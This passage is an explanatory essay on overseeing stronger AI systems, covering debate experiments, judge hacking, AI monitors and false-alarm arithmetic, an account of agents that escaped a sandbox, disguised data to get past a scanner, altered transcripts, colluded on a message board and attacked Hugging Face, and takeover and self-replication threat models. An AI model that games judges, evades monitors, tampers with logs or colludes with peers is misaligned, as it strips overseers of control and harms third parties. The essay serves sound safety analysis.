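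When the judge and debaters have the same information, a debater can help only by understanding more, so this case is closer to the problem of a weaker AI judging a stronger one. Elasky and colleagues studied it with 976 programming problems and 120 abstract puzzles. A strong model proposed an answer, an equally strong critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker judge decided whether the answer was correct. For comparison, the proposer sometimes argued for its answer without a critic.

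The critic helped in three of the five pairings of debaters and judges, raising the judge's score by 7 to 16 points on a measure that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers. Most of the gain came from catching wrong answers, which judges in these pairings endorsed 7 to 10 percentage points less often. In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right from wrong, and the judge checked much less itself once it had a critique to read. A single critique gave nearly all the benefit, and further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference.

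Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest that the overseer needs a critic better than itself. The most likely candidate, though, is another copy of the strong system, which isn't yet trusted. Engels and colleagues note that advanced debaters might work together to deceive the judge, but they leave this out of their estimates.

Human judges may benefit more from debate than AI judges do. In five experiments, Carro and colleagues asked 507 people to judge claims about ten scientific and technical developments unfamiliar to most of the public. They chose participants so that about half started with a false belief about the general topic. After people read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, their accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. It did not improve when they heard from a single advocate. Groups using weighted voting did best, improving from 45.8 to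 65.3 per cent. These are real gains from a low start, but an overseer that is right 58 or even 65 per cent of the time is too unreliable to be left in charge of a factory.

The AI judges gave less consistent results. When the researchers had not first given the models a belief about the topic, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.3 to 79.0 per cent, a drop that just missed statistical significance. Adding more AI judges didn't significantly help. When a panel consisted of copies of one model, judges in a correct minority switched to the wrong answer more often than judges in a mistaken minority switched to the right one. Panels of different models showed the opposite pattern, which is a reason not to build a committee of overseers from a single model.

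The best format may also depend on how weak the judge is. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compared debate with a cooperative procedure in which two advisers work through their disagreements step by step. With one pair of advisers, the cooperative procedure beat debate by 6.3 percentage points on average for the weakest judges, but did worse than debate for two stronger groups of judges, by 3.7 and 2.8 points.

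### Judges under pressure

An overseer that judges well at first may do worse once another system has been trained against it. Developers often train a model by rewarding the answers that an AI judge approves. The model can then learn to win approval without being right, which researchers call reward hacking or judge hacking.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, tested debate as a way to help a weaker AI judge a stronger one. The team trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on hard mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. The judge could solve about 67 per cent of the problems alone and never saw the answer key. In ordinary training, its approval of the model's solutions kept rising while their accuracy fell. The team then trained the same model both to write solutions and to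 criticise them, rewarding it in each role for persuading the judge.

With the critic present, the judge stayed accurate for much longer. The model's best accuracy was 74.7 per cent, compared with 72.6 per cent without a critic and 77.3 per cent when the team rewarded it using the true answers. Debate recovered about 45 per cent of the gap between the latter two. The increase is small, but the model also kept its accuracy as training went on. That is valuable because a developer without the true answers cannot tell when the judge has started to fail and training should stop.

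In early trials of debate, the critic wrote longer and longer attacks until it won on almost every problem, so the team had to limit their length. Kenton and colleagues think that players trained through debate will learn to hack the judge by default unless developers restrict them. In another experiment, the team trained the critic with the true answers. It learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones accurately but was slow to learn how to convince the judge, so a capable critic may not be enough.

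Kenton and colleagues observed faster hacking when they weakened their judge, but Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, questions whether the gap in ability between model and judge is the main cause. He trained two small models on school mathematics problems against judges that were mostly at least as large as the models. The best judge, with seven billion parameters, accepted 16 per cent of one model's wrong answers and 22 per cent of the other's before training, and 47 and 54 per cent late in training. In one answer that it accepted, the model had added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31 instead of 41. This sum is easy to check, so an overseer can fail even when checking an answer is easier than producing one.

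The other judges eventually accepted between 76 and 99 per cent of wrong answers. Judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones at the start generally held up better. In one planned comparison, the judge with the larger lead over its model failed 3.5 times sooner than a better judge with a smaller lead. Wang had only 12 combinations of model and judge and could not formally separate the effect of a judge's initial ability from that of its lead over the model. If he is right, keeping the capability gap small will not protect an overseer that is a poor judge to begin with, and developers should test how it performs after a system has spent time optimising against it.

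### When the answer comes too late

All these experiments test judgements about text, code, puzzles or games, and most of them have an answer key. Because every mathematics problem had a known solution, Kenton and colleagues could see that their judge was failing. They think the most critical open question is whether debate would still help where nobody can readily verify the answer. Wargames comes closest to testing action in the physical world, but a language model decided what each move achieved. Engels and colleagues point out that an AI may be able to describe an escape without being able to carry it out.

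Suppose the pump factory's AI proposes to store used solvent in an underground pit. Two debaters can argue about the soil and the lining, and the overseer can pick the better argument within a minute. But the correct choice may depend on what the groundwater looks like in ten years. The overseer can't learn much from such cases, because each result takes too long and is too expensive to get. Even Wang's small training runs scored at least 9,600 answers (64 at each of at least 150 steps), and it isn't practical to dig that many pits and check them for leaks.

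A computer simulation of the pit would give quick answers, but they would be only as accurate as its model of the soil. A system that trains against the simulation can learn to exploit its errors, just as it can learn to exploit a judge's. An overseer could insist on cheap, quick physical tests, such as running water through a pipe before putting solvent in it. For the pit itself, the first reliable sign of a mistake might be solvent in the town's wells, by which time it would be too late to withdraw the approval.

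## How well do AI monitors catch other AIs today?

An overseer that wrongly approved the solvent pit could still limit the damage if it noticed the leak early. AI monitors look for trouble while a system is running by reviewing another AI's behaviour and flagging or blocking some of it. Developers already use them on software agents. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke through several limits while some of the company's monitors were running and others were switched off, so there is now a record of how monitoring works outside experiments.

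### What a monitor sees and when it acts

The simplest monitors read an agent's instructions, its outputs and its actions, such as the commands it sends to a computer. Some also read its chain of thought, the working notes that many models write before they act. Others use signals from inside the model, such as which parts of a text it attended to.

Großmann distinguishes synchronous monitoring, which checks an action before it happens, from asynchronous monitoring, which reviews it afterwards. Reviewing afterwards doesn't delay the work, as checking first does, but it may come too late to prevent harm.

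*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) gives Google DeepMind's reasons for using cheap AI judges as monitors. Careful oversight, such as a debate in front of a human judge, costs too much to apply to every action. A limited amount of it should be enough to make a system behave well on average, but it can miss rare failures. For example, a system might behave well throughout training, then misbehave once it has strong evidence that it is in real use. A cheap judge can check far more of the system's actions.

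Shah and colleagues accept that judges that use little compute will be less accurate than careful oversight and typically weaker than the systems they oversee. Training has already taught the system to behave well in common situations, so the monitor is most needed in unfamiliar ones, where its own judgement is least reliable.

Shah and colleagues therefore want a monitor to detect when it is uncertain and refer the case for further review. A filter that uses little compute would flag almost everything suspicious, along with much that is innocent, and pass it to stronger monitors that use more. The system could then replace a suspicious action with one from a more trusted AI, or send the case for a detailed audit. Shah and colleagues think that, unless speed is critical, even a very confident flag should usually lead to an audit instead of an immediate shutdown, because few monitors will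 be precise enough to justify shutting down.

### Ten harmful actions in a million

False alarms are a problem even for a very accurate monitor. Suppose a company's agents take a million actions a day and ten of them are harmful. The monitor catches 99 per cent of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. It will raise about 10 true alarms and 10,000 false ones each day, so only about one alarm in a thousand is real. If each alarm takes five minutes to check, the company needs more than 100 people working eight-hour days. Because almost every alarm they check is false, they may stop looking carefully.

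Using monitors in sequence can reduce the number of false alarms. If a second monitor with the same error rates reviews only the flagged actions, about 9.8 true alarms and 100 false ones remain. A third monitor would leave about 9.7 true alarms and one false one, which one person could check in an hour.

This assumes the monitors make their mistakes independently. If the same innocent actions mislead all three, the later monitors will remove few false alarms. Each extra stage also gives a harmful action another chance to get through.

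Judging longer stretches of work can help too. Suppose the million actions come from 1,000 sessions of equal length, and all ten harmful actions are in one session. A monitor that judges whole sessions with the same error rates has a 99 per cent chance of catching that session and raises only about ten false alarms. A long session may be harder to judge than a single action, but a monitor that wrongly flagged 5 per cent of sessions would still raise only about 50 false alarms a day.

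### A model that kept trying

OpenAI moved to monitoring whole sessions because checks on single actions had failed. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes limited internal use of a model that the company designed to work alone for very long periods. One task was to improve the training of a small language model for a public benchmark. OpenAI told the model to post its results only on Slack, the company's internal chat, but the model followed the benchmark's instructions to post on GitHub, a public site for sharing code.

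To do so, it spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the closed computing environment meant to block outside access. Earlier models had given up at that point. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other participants had already seen the idea. Six later record-setting entries cite it, including one by Claude Opus 4.7, a model from OpenAI's rival Anthropic.

In another case, the model tried to retrieve other systems' private solutions to a problem. An automatic scanner blocked its first attempt, so it disguised what it was sending. Each step could look acceptable on its own, but nobody would have approved the result. The model told the user, and wrote in its reasoning, that it was bypassing the scanner.

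OpenAI says limited, monitored use revealed these problems, but doesn't say how quickly anyone noticed them. It paused access and built a monitor that follows the whole sequence of actions. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. The decision therefore rests with someone who knows the task but also wants it finished.

OpenAI then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, though OpenAI gives no catch rate. It judged all the missed actions to be of low severity. One of them was a command to stop every process the model had permission to stop. The command timed out before it ran, so its low rating may be partly due to luck. OpenAI has seen no serious breach in the several weeks since it restored access, which is encouraging, but it could have missed one.

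### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI published that account on 20 July 2026. On the same day, it found evidence that some of its other agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents had been taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI had turned off some of its usual safeguards to measure the agents' full ability, and relied on isolation to keep them from reaching the internet or each other.

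METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigated the attack with help from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended, and they were looking for a way to fool the scorer. They believed it would check whether they had solved their tasks by the intended method, but OpenAI had not built that check into the test.

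OpenAI's technical report on the incident, published in August, shows that the company had several warnings.

| Date in 2026 | Warning | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board, and saw forbidden internet access | Agents were still exchanging messages in June |
| 27 June | A security tool detected agents probing the internal network | Staff traced the activity to the test and the message board, and advised that the test did not need to stop |
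| 5 July | Monitoring systems raised an alert after heavy agent activity had caused an outage | Staff found that agents had gained administrator control, took the affected system offline and made repairs; tests resumed on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that someone had broken into its systems | OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer, to ask about OpenAI's own data |
| 19 July | The security tool detected unusual account activity | OpenAI found the link to Hugging Face on 20 July and blocked the test |

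The agents reached the internet on 8 July and broke into Hugging Face on 11 July. Hugging Face stopped the attack on 13 July by cutting off their access, a week before OpenAI realised that its own agents were probably responsible.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) highlighted the alert of 27 June, two weeks before the break-in. The tool had worked, and staff had correctly traced the activity to its source. Their mistake was to let it continue, which they may have done because signs of hacking have an obvious innocent explanation in a test of hacking ability. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not grasp the significance of the message board even after the outage in July.

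On 19 July, the agents moved faster than the people responding. The security tool raised its alert at 12:03 UTC. By 14:43, agents had gained access to 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool. By 15:59, they had full control of an underlying machine. Responders began removing the agents' access early on 20 July, about half a day after the alert.

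OpenAI says that its current chain-of-thought monitor would have caught the early activity and alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. It also tested auto-review, a customer safeguard in which a second model checks risky actions before they run. In preliminary experiments, auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in every run tested. These results suggest that OpenAI missed the early activity in large part because it had aimed its chain-of-thought monitoring mainly at internal coding work. But they are OpenAI's own findings about an attack it already knew about, and METR's investigation did not cover how well the safeguards worked.

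An earlier alert would also have helped only if staff had responded better than they did on 27 June. Under OpenAI's new procedure, staff who receive one of the most severe alerts should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This reverses the default on 27 June, when staff needed a reason to stop. The company is also working on a way to end tests automatically if nobody responds. The new procedure will be practical only if severe false alarms are rare.

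Monitoring one session at a time would have missed part of the pattern. A message in a shared store may look harmless until someone sees that hundreds of other agents are replying to it. On 19 July, agents running on a different model regained administrator control using material that earlier agents had left behind. An overseer therefore has to track connections between sessions. A single monitor with access to every record would find these connections most easily, but it would also concentrate power in whoever controlled it.

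The test's 898 tasks included 198 (22 per cent) that no model had ever solved, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to join the board when allowed to reason for longer. A developer with limited money for monitoring could focus it on long runs in which the agent is making no legitimate progress.

### Reading the agents' reasoning

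In *Governing AI Agents*, the legal scholar Kolt (2025) warned that monitoring might not work on agents that make uninterpretable decisions at unprecedented speed and scale. The July attack supports his concern about speed and scale, but the agents' reasoning was often easy to interpret. They wrote plainly about cheating and deceiving the scorer, and OpenAI found little evidence that they were trying to deceive human reviewers.

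The monitored AIs tried to falsify the record of their actions. METR found altered entries in at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts it received, about 7 per cent. These alterations were small tests, and setting them up left visible traces. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately use. The two organisations may be describing different logs or different runs. Either way, a monitor needs a record that the AI it oversees cannot edit.

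The agents made no similar effort to disguise their reasoning, even though a scorer with the full transcript could have read it. METR doesn't know why, but one possible explanation it gives is that OpenAI tries not to train its models on their chains of thought, so the agents may never have learned to hide them.

If that is correct, reasoning will stay readable only as long as developers avoid training against it. Großmann cites studies by Baker, Korbak and their colleagues in which training against a chain-of-thought monitor encouraged models to conceal misbehaviour. Because a model can learn to fool any judge used in its training, Shah and colleagues recommend keeping some inspection methods out of training to check whether bad behaviour has really stopped.

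This advice will be hard to follow, because a monitor that finds bad behaviour also gives the developer something to train against. After the attack, OpenAI announced wider chain-of-thought monitoring and more use of training rewards that discourage misaligned behaviour. If those rewards depend on what the model writes in its reasoning, they could weaken the monitor. Großmann also reports a 2026 study by Kale and colleagues, which found that monitoring became less reliable when agents knew they were being observed.

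Even reasoning that people can read is hard to review in large amounts. METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI and used about $400,000 of free computing credits, mostly to have AI models read material that people had no time to read. They describe those models as often unreliable. One automated search for altered transcripts missed the alterations made by the agent that had started the main message board. Another search found that at least 20 per cent of agents were interested in tampering with their transcripts, while earlier searches with looser criteria had put the figure at around 50 per cent. A monitor's results can therefore depend heavily on the criteria people give it.

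### Can people trust the monitor?

A monitor might also recognise a breach and choose not to report it. Shah and colleagues call this judge-policy collusion, where the judge is the monitor and the policy is the AI it oversees. They consider the risk limited because a judge only evaluates outputs and has few other ways to affect the world. That reasoning applies less to an overseer that can also halt a factory or lock its doors.

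Using the previous generation of AI as the monitor, as in a chain of overseers, works only if that generation is safe. Developers could instead choose a monitor too limited to collude, which they can test for. But a weaker monitor widens the capability gap, and the Guards did worse with a wider gap in the games that Engels and colleagues ran.

To collude with another AI, a monitor has to keep silent reliably, and testers can exploit this. If it ignores each harmful action with a probability of one half, it will let all of five such actions through only about 3 per cent of the time. Shah and colleagues therefore suggest planting false breaches, made by slightly altering real records, to see whether the monitor reports them. The pump factory's owners could slip a fake order for unapproved motors among the genuine ones. The test fails if the monitor can recognise the fakes, or if the two AIs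 share a signal that the testers don't know about. Großmann cites work by Motwani and colleagues showing that AI agents can hide their coordination inside ordinary-looking messages.

The July attack gives some indirect evidence about whether AIs would report each other. METR looked at 533 agents that had used the message board for at least four hours before the attack began, and more than 90 per cent of them quickly joined in. They recognised that the attack was outside their task and unethical, but they expected the research to be useful to the whole group and were generally inclined to help their "peers". Großmann quotes one agent that decided to continue after noting that its task was impossible and that there were "peers doing it". Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others.

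None of these agents had the job of monitoring the others, and all of them could gain from the same cheat. A model assigned to report breaches might behave differently. Still, the attack is a reason not to assume that some AIs in a large group will object when the others misbehave. The agents ran on only two models, and copies of the same model are likely to be persuaded by the same arguments.

Monitors can fail together without colluding, because models with similar training may overlook the same things. If two monitors each miss 1 per cent of breaches and their mistakes are independent, one breach in 10,000 will get past both. If the second monitor misses half of what gets past the first, one in 200 will. METR had to use GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the July transcripts, some of which came from agents running on the same model. METR attributes the cases its searches missed mainly to the complexity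 of the alterations, and there is no sign that the model was protecting its copies. But a model from a different family would have been a more independent check.

Monitors can also differ in the evidence they use. The alerts of 27 June and 19 July came from a tool that detects unusual activity on networks and accounts, which is unlikely to share the blind spots of a model that reads chains of thought. OpenAI now recommends several overlapping, independent controls, so that an attacker has to defeat all of them. The credentials that agents obtained on 19 July show how easily this independence can fail, because two monitors are not separate if an agent can find the keys to both in the same store.

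Outside audits are another safeguard. Großmann mentions a 2026 audit by Rein and Kaufman that found gaps in the coverage of monitoring systems already in use. METR's investigation shows both the value of outsiders and the limits on them. Its staff saw more than a thousand full transcripts and took no payment beyond the computing credits. But OpenAI had invited them, agreed with them on what to cover, and could remove confidential material from their report. METR says it stands by its conclusions, but acknowledges that not wanting to discourage other companies from inviting investigators affected some drafting and redaction decisions.

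The usual last resort is to call a human. People may know things the monitor doesn't, and they don't share its training. But on 27 June, people who had the alert and knew about the message board still let the test continue. Escalation adds safety only when the people alerted have time to investigate and the authority to stop the work.

### From software to machinery

The people investigating these incidents had an unusually complete record. METR could search about 1.2 million entries from the message board weeks later, and OpenAI could date many of the agents' steps to the minute. There is no such record of what happens in a factory hall. The detection rates OpenAI hopes to achieve by reading chains of thought are also little guide to how well an overseer would do if it could see only the machines, perhaps because another company built the AI controlling them.

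OpenAI could also repair much of the damage to its own systems. Its staff removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created, disabled 311 repositories that the agents had used for messages, and began rebuilding the compromised machines. Stopping the test put nobody in danger. But in Shah and colleagues' example of an AI driving a car, cutting off the AI could cause a crash.

Much physical work is slow, which helps the overseer. OpenAI discovered what the agents had done 12 days after they first accessed the internet. An overseer that slow might still find a second production line before it was finished, but it would be too late to stop an AI that only had to open a chlorine valve.

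## What would it take to stop a dangerous action in the physical world?

To stop a dangerous physical action, such as a factory AI opening a chlorine valve, an overseer needs sensors where the action happens, a way to work out which system is responsible, machines or people that can get there and intervene, and enough time to do all this before the harm occurs. By contrast, a monitor that reviews an AI's written outputs receives them as text and can block one by not passing it on.

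### Sensing, attribution and reach

Sensors often need time to produce a reliable result. Suppose the pump factory draws 400 kilowatts on average, typically varying by 50 kilowatts from day to day, and the undeclared second line adds 40. A single day's reading can't reveal the line, because the ordinary variation is larger than the increase. But if the daily variations are independent, a thirty-day average varies by only about 9 kilowatts (50 divided by the square root of 30), so a rise of 40 stands out. The meter can reveal a production line in about a month, but it is too slow to help against an act that takes a second, so the valve itself needs a sensor or a lock.

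The AI could hide the second production line's electricity use by slowing the approved line so that the factory's total stays the same. The factory would then ship fewer pumps for the same electricity, so an overseer that also counts pumps would still notice. An AI can falsify a work order much more easily than it can keep energy use, materials and finished goods consistent with each other.

The overseer may also find machines without knowing who built them. Suppose a camera shows ten unfamiliar machines in a field between two factories, each run by a different company's AI. The parts came through a dealer, and the workers who assembled the machines thought it was an ordinary job. If the overseer shuts down the wrong factory, a town that depends on it for pumps loses its supply, and the AI that had the machines built can continue.

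Defenders can sometimes stop an attack without attributing it. In July 2026, Hugging Face cut off the agents attacking it without knowing who they were, but the agents stayed active inside OpenAI and did more damage there. Attribution lets a defender stop the source of an attack instead of only protecting one target.

*The Decision Path to Control AI Risks Completely* (Tao, 2025) argues that people can keep the ability to stop an AI's physical actions because AI is software running on chips that humans control, and it can act physically only through digital signals. If the power switches for those chips stay analog and under human control, no program can operate them. Tao has not tested this argument, and accepts that enforcement would be extremely challenging because AI has many users with different motives and is becoming more persuasive. In the factory, a hand-operated switch would stop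 the main controller, but a machine with its own battery and small computer would keep running.

### Ten machines that double every week

Delay is especially dangerous when the machines can build more machines. Suppose the AI starts with ten machines, and their number doubles every week. They reach 1,000 after about 6.6 weeks, since log<sub>2</sub>(1,000/10) is about 6.6. If the overseer notices them at that point and needs four weeks to respond, they double four more times, to 16,000.

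| Machines when the overseer notices | Weeks since the start | Machines after a one-week response | Machines after a four-week response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.3 | 200 | 1,600 |
| 1,000 | 6.6 | 2,000 | 16,000 |
| 10,000 | 10.0 | 20,000 | 160,000 |

An overseer that detects the machines when there are 100 of them, instead of 1,000, gains 3.3 weeks. Responding 3.3 weeks faster would help as much, and may be cheaper than making sensors ten times as sensitive.

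Nobody has built a machine that can copy itself from raw materials in a week. Any real machine would need parts that are hard to make, such as motors and computer chips, and copying would slow when those ran out. A defender that controls the supply of one essential part can slow the copying without finding the machines, unless the AI has stockpiled the part or can do without it.

### Active shields

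People worked on this problem decades before AI agents existed. In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler (1986) considered assemblers, hypothetical machines that would build things molecule by molecule and could copy themselves. He thought a dangerous replicator would be far simpler to design than a system that could stop it, just as a bacterium is far simpler than an immune system. Even careful preparation would then leave a period in which the threat was possible and the defence was not ready.

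To get through that period, Drexler suggested that developers give replicators a counter that limits the number of copies, or make them depend on a special chemical found only in the laboratory. He also suggested that engineers experiment in sealed laboratories the size of a thumb, which would burn their contents if anyone tried to open them. But he expected other groups to develop assemblers eventually, and he thought no fixed wall would hold against a large, organised attack.

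His longer-term answer was the active shield, an automated defence that would find and fight dangerous replicators much as white blood cells fight germs. Designers would develop shields through an arms race in sealed laboratories, with some teams building threats and others building defences. They would then test the best shields in Earthlike environments in space.

Drexler argued that such a defence should be possible because similar ones already exist. Cells resist viruses, bodies resist bacteria, and societies use police against criminals. These defenders fight on home ground, with prepared positions, detailed local knowledge, stockpiles and allies. He thought these examples also suggested that "AI systems can control AI systems."

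The comparison between a worldwide shield and biological defences is weaker than it looks. Drexler acknowledges that defences in nature have often failed. A species can survive losing many of its members, but humanity has only one biosphere. Immune systems also sometimes attack the body they protect, and a worldwide shield that malfunctioned in the same way could be as dangerous as the replicators.

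Drexler's argument also relies on a large head start. He expected whoever built assemblers first to gain an overwhelming military advantage for a time and use it to stop rivals from catching up. The shield would then have to defend only against what someone could gather in secret. If automated engineering worked a million times faster than human engineers, the shield could receive a million years' worth of design work in one year. Drexler did not claim to know who would win if two powers had assemblers and kept racing, so his confidence does not extend to an overseer facing an equal.

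### How much warning physics gives

In *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, Freitas (2000) estimated how quickly Drexler's worst case could unfold, in which microscopic machines consume living things to make copies of themselves. He estimated that the smallest workable machine would contain about 70 million atoms and need at least 100 seconds to copy itself. If nothing else limited their growth, machines descended from a single one could use up all the carbon in living things in about 7,600 seconds, or just over two hours.

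Heat is the main obstacle to the machines' rapid growth. Freitas assumed that building each kilogram of machine would release about 100 megajoules, so a fast-growing population would heat its surroundings. If the machines kept the Earth's average surface temperature at 27°C or below, heat would start to limit them when they made up only 0.001 per cent of the mass of living things. The remaining 17 or so doublings would then take around seven months instead of half an hour.

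A slower population would be harder to notice. Freitas calculated that one slow enough to warm the Earth by only about 4°C would take about 20 months to finish. He put that amount of warming near the threshold for immediate detection by climate measurements. A faster population would produce more heat and be noticed sooner, so he concluded that people who kept watch would have time to respond.

Waste heat is good evidence for an overseer to use because a hostile system can't avoid producing it, but the amount depends on the system's design. Freitas notes that Drexler thought 0.1 megajoules per kilogram might be possible in theory. At that efficiency, the last doubling could take about 1,000 seconds without boiling the water in living things. Freitas knew of no design that could achieve this, but an unconstrained AI would have a reason to look for one.

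Machines that float in the air would give much less warning. Freitas considered a "gray dust" that feeds on carbon dioxide and sunlight and copies itself about every 46 minutes. After 1.85 days it would block 1 per cent of sunlight, which instruments could detect. It would block all sunlight after 2.0 days, so defenders would have about three and a half hours to respond after detecting it.

Freitas suggests that improved dust monitors might detect the machines when they are a million times rarer, but because the population grows exponentially, this would give the defenders only about ten and a half extra hours.

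Freitas's proposed clean-up would take longer than the original warning time. Defenders would release 88 kilograms of tiny net-carrying robots at each of a million sites, and the nets would need about 24 hours to sweep the atmosphere once. He still expected the defenders to catch up, because the dust runs on sunlight and would stop growing exponentially once it blocked the sky. The dust would then need another 72 days to use up the carbon in the air. The defence works only if someone has already built the robots and placed them around the world.

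Freitas argues that defenders have three advantages while the replicators are still multiplying. They can prepare large forces beforehand, they don't have to reproduce and fight at the same time, and disabling a complex machine usually takes fewer resources than building one. Once the replicators stop copying themselves and start destroying things, he thinks only preparation remains fully effective. By then the attacker also benefits from destruction being easier than construction.

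He also gives a rule for how many defenders are needed to stop the growth. If defenders and replicators are the same size, the ratio of defenders to replicators must be at least the time needed to disable one replicator divided by the time a replicator takes to copy itself. In the factory example, suppose a repair crew counts as one defender and disables one machine a day. If the machines double every seven days, it takes 143 crews to hold their number at 1,000. If the owner waits four weeks to respond, there will be 16,000 machines, and it will take nearly 2,300 crews to keep that number from growing.

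Freitas recommended a moratorium on building machines that forage and copy themselves, research on defences, and constant infrared surveillance of the Earth's surface. In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004), he and Ralph Merkle still thought effective countermeasures should be feasible but would take significant effort to develop and deploy. They opposed a wider ban on research into molecular manufacturing because they expected it to fail and to slow mainly the responsible groups working on defences.

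### When more investment helps the defender

The offence-defence balance is the relative ease of attacking and defending. One common measure is cost. If an attacker has to spend $3 million to overcome a $1 million defence, the ratio is 3 to 1. *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) points out that this ratio may change when both sides spend more, even if neither gets a new kind of weapon.

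Suppose a country builds a wall along half of its border. The wall is nearly useless because an attacker can walk around it. Walling the whole border would cost twice as much but be far more than twice as effective.

Their model of software attacks makes the effect easy to calculate. A program has N vulnerabilities. The attacker finds A of them and the defender finds and repairs D, with each side's discoveries random and independent of the other's. The expected number that the attacker can still use is

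S = A × (1 − D/N)

Suppose there are 100 weaknesses to find. If each side finds 10, the attacker can expect to have 9 that the defender missed. If each finds 50, the attacker can expect 25. If each finds 90, the number falls back to 9, and if each finds all 100, it is zero. Equal improvements in both sides' tools therefore help the attacker at first and the defender later. Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern in a model of ground invasions, where small armies leave gaps in a defensive line and large ones can fill them.

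The pump factory can illustrate the four conditions under which the pattern appears. First, a lock and a camera must be enough to protect any one door. Second, the owners must be able to afford them for every door. Third, until every door is protected, the AI must be able to use one the owners missed. Fourth, the AI must get something out if any door fails and nothing if they all hold.

Garfinkel and Dafoe assume a finite set of weak points that the defender can eventually cover, as the owners could if the factory had twenty doors to guard. But an AI that can use any physically possible option may keep finding new weak points. It might fly parts out through a roof vent or persuade a driver to carry them, and the owners can't guard an opening they haven't thought of, so this part of the case for defence is weakest against the systems that most need an overseer.

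Software fits the model better, because a program has a finite amount of code. But developers keep adding code, and some of it contains new vulnerabilities. Garfinkel and Dafoe think defence would clearly have the advantage in the long run if defenders could find most of the vulnerabilities in their systems faster than new ones appeared. They think the conditions are unlikely to hold for missile defence but may hold for defence against drone swarms.

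Garfinkel and Dafoe also found that defenders do better when both sides tend to find the same vulnerabilities. An overseer that runs on the same model as the system it oversees could therefore have an advantage, since it would tend to find the same vulnerabilities and could repair them. But this similarity is a disadvantage in monitoring, because two copies of a model may overlook the same breach.

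### A thousand attempts

Even a very good defence can fail if the attacker gets enough tries. Suppose an overseer stops 99.9 per cent of attempts and the attempts are independent. Its chance of stopping all of 1,000 attempts is 0.999<sup>1000</sup>, or about 37 per cent, so there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one succeeds. To keep that chance at 1 per cent, the overseer would have to stop about 99.999 per cent of attempts.

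Real attempts are rarely independent. If the AI tries the same trick 1,000 times against the same lock, the attempts may all fail for the same reason, and the chance that any of them succeeds could stay close to 0.1 per cent. But an intelligent attacker would vary its methods and learn from its failures, which could make later attempts more likely to succeed.

The calculation also assumes that the attacker can keep trying after it fails. Attribution helps most by letting the overseer prevent those further attempts. Suppose each failed attempt carries a 1 per cent chance that the overseer identifies the source and shuts it down for good. The chance that the attacker ever succeeds is then about 9 per cent, however many attempts it plans. If the chance of being identified and shut down rises to 10 per cent per failure, the attacker's chance of success falls to about 1 per cent. An overseer with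 imperfect safeguards can therefore do fairly well if it is good at identifying attackers. This stops working if the AI has many copies or can get strangers to make the attempts, because shutting down one source leaves the others free to continue.

### Can one weak domain defeat the whole defence?

A defender also has to guard against several kinds of attack at once. In *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*, Barten and Martin (2025) propose that the whole defence fails if attackers can win in just one domain, such as biology or computer security, and that win is enough for a takeover. They call this the single domain theorem.

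Barten and Martin contrast this with the Swiss cheese model of safety, in which several imperfect layers each stop some of the attacks that others miss. The difference is whether an attack has to get through every layer or can choose between routes. If attacks have to pass three independent layers that each stop 90 per cent of them, only one in 1,000 gets through. If an attacker can try five separate domains, and the defences in each work 99 per cent of the time, the chance that all five work is about 95 per cent. Adding layers to one route makes that route safer but doesn't protect routes that bypass them.

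The statement is true but not very informative as a theorem, because "enough for a takeover" already contains most of the conclusion. It matters only if such a domain exists. Barten and Martin's example is an AI that escapes from training, persuades someone to copy it to a computer connected to a weapon of mass destruction, fires the weapon and threatens to do it again. This attack uses hacking, persuasion and weapons, so defenders in any of those areas might interrupt it.

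To take over the world, an AI would also have to keep itself running after winning a fight. Even if it disabled every bank and telephone network, it would still need electricity, spare parts and repairs, and for now people provide most of these. Defenders who lost control of their computers could still send engineers to disconnect cables. Barten and Martin acknowledge that nobody knows exactly how strong an AI would have to be in a single domain to take over.

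However, the overseer's task is to keep people safe, and an AI could do terrible harm without gaining control of anything. Barten and Martin describe a "blitz", in which an AI that expects its developers to shut it down attacks early despite poor odds. It might also misjudge its chances. Such an attack could kill a great many people even if the takeover failed. The theorem is therefore more worrying if we replace "enough for a takeover" with "enough to cause a catastrophe", because more domains probably meet the lower standard.

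### Where each domain stands

Barten and Martin include a table estimating the balance in six areas as of mid-2025. They call these assessments speculative and give no measurements to support them, so the table is best read as informed guesses. They also disclose that they used AI to help write the article, and Barten says in a comment below it that about half of the text had no AI assistance.

| Domain | Barten and Martin's estimate | What advanced AI might add to the defence |
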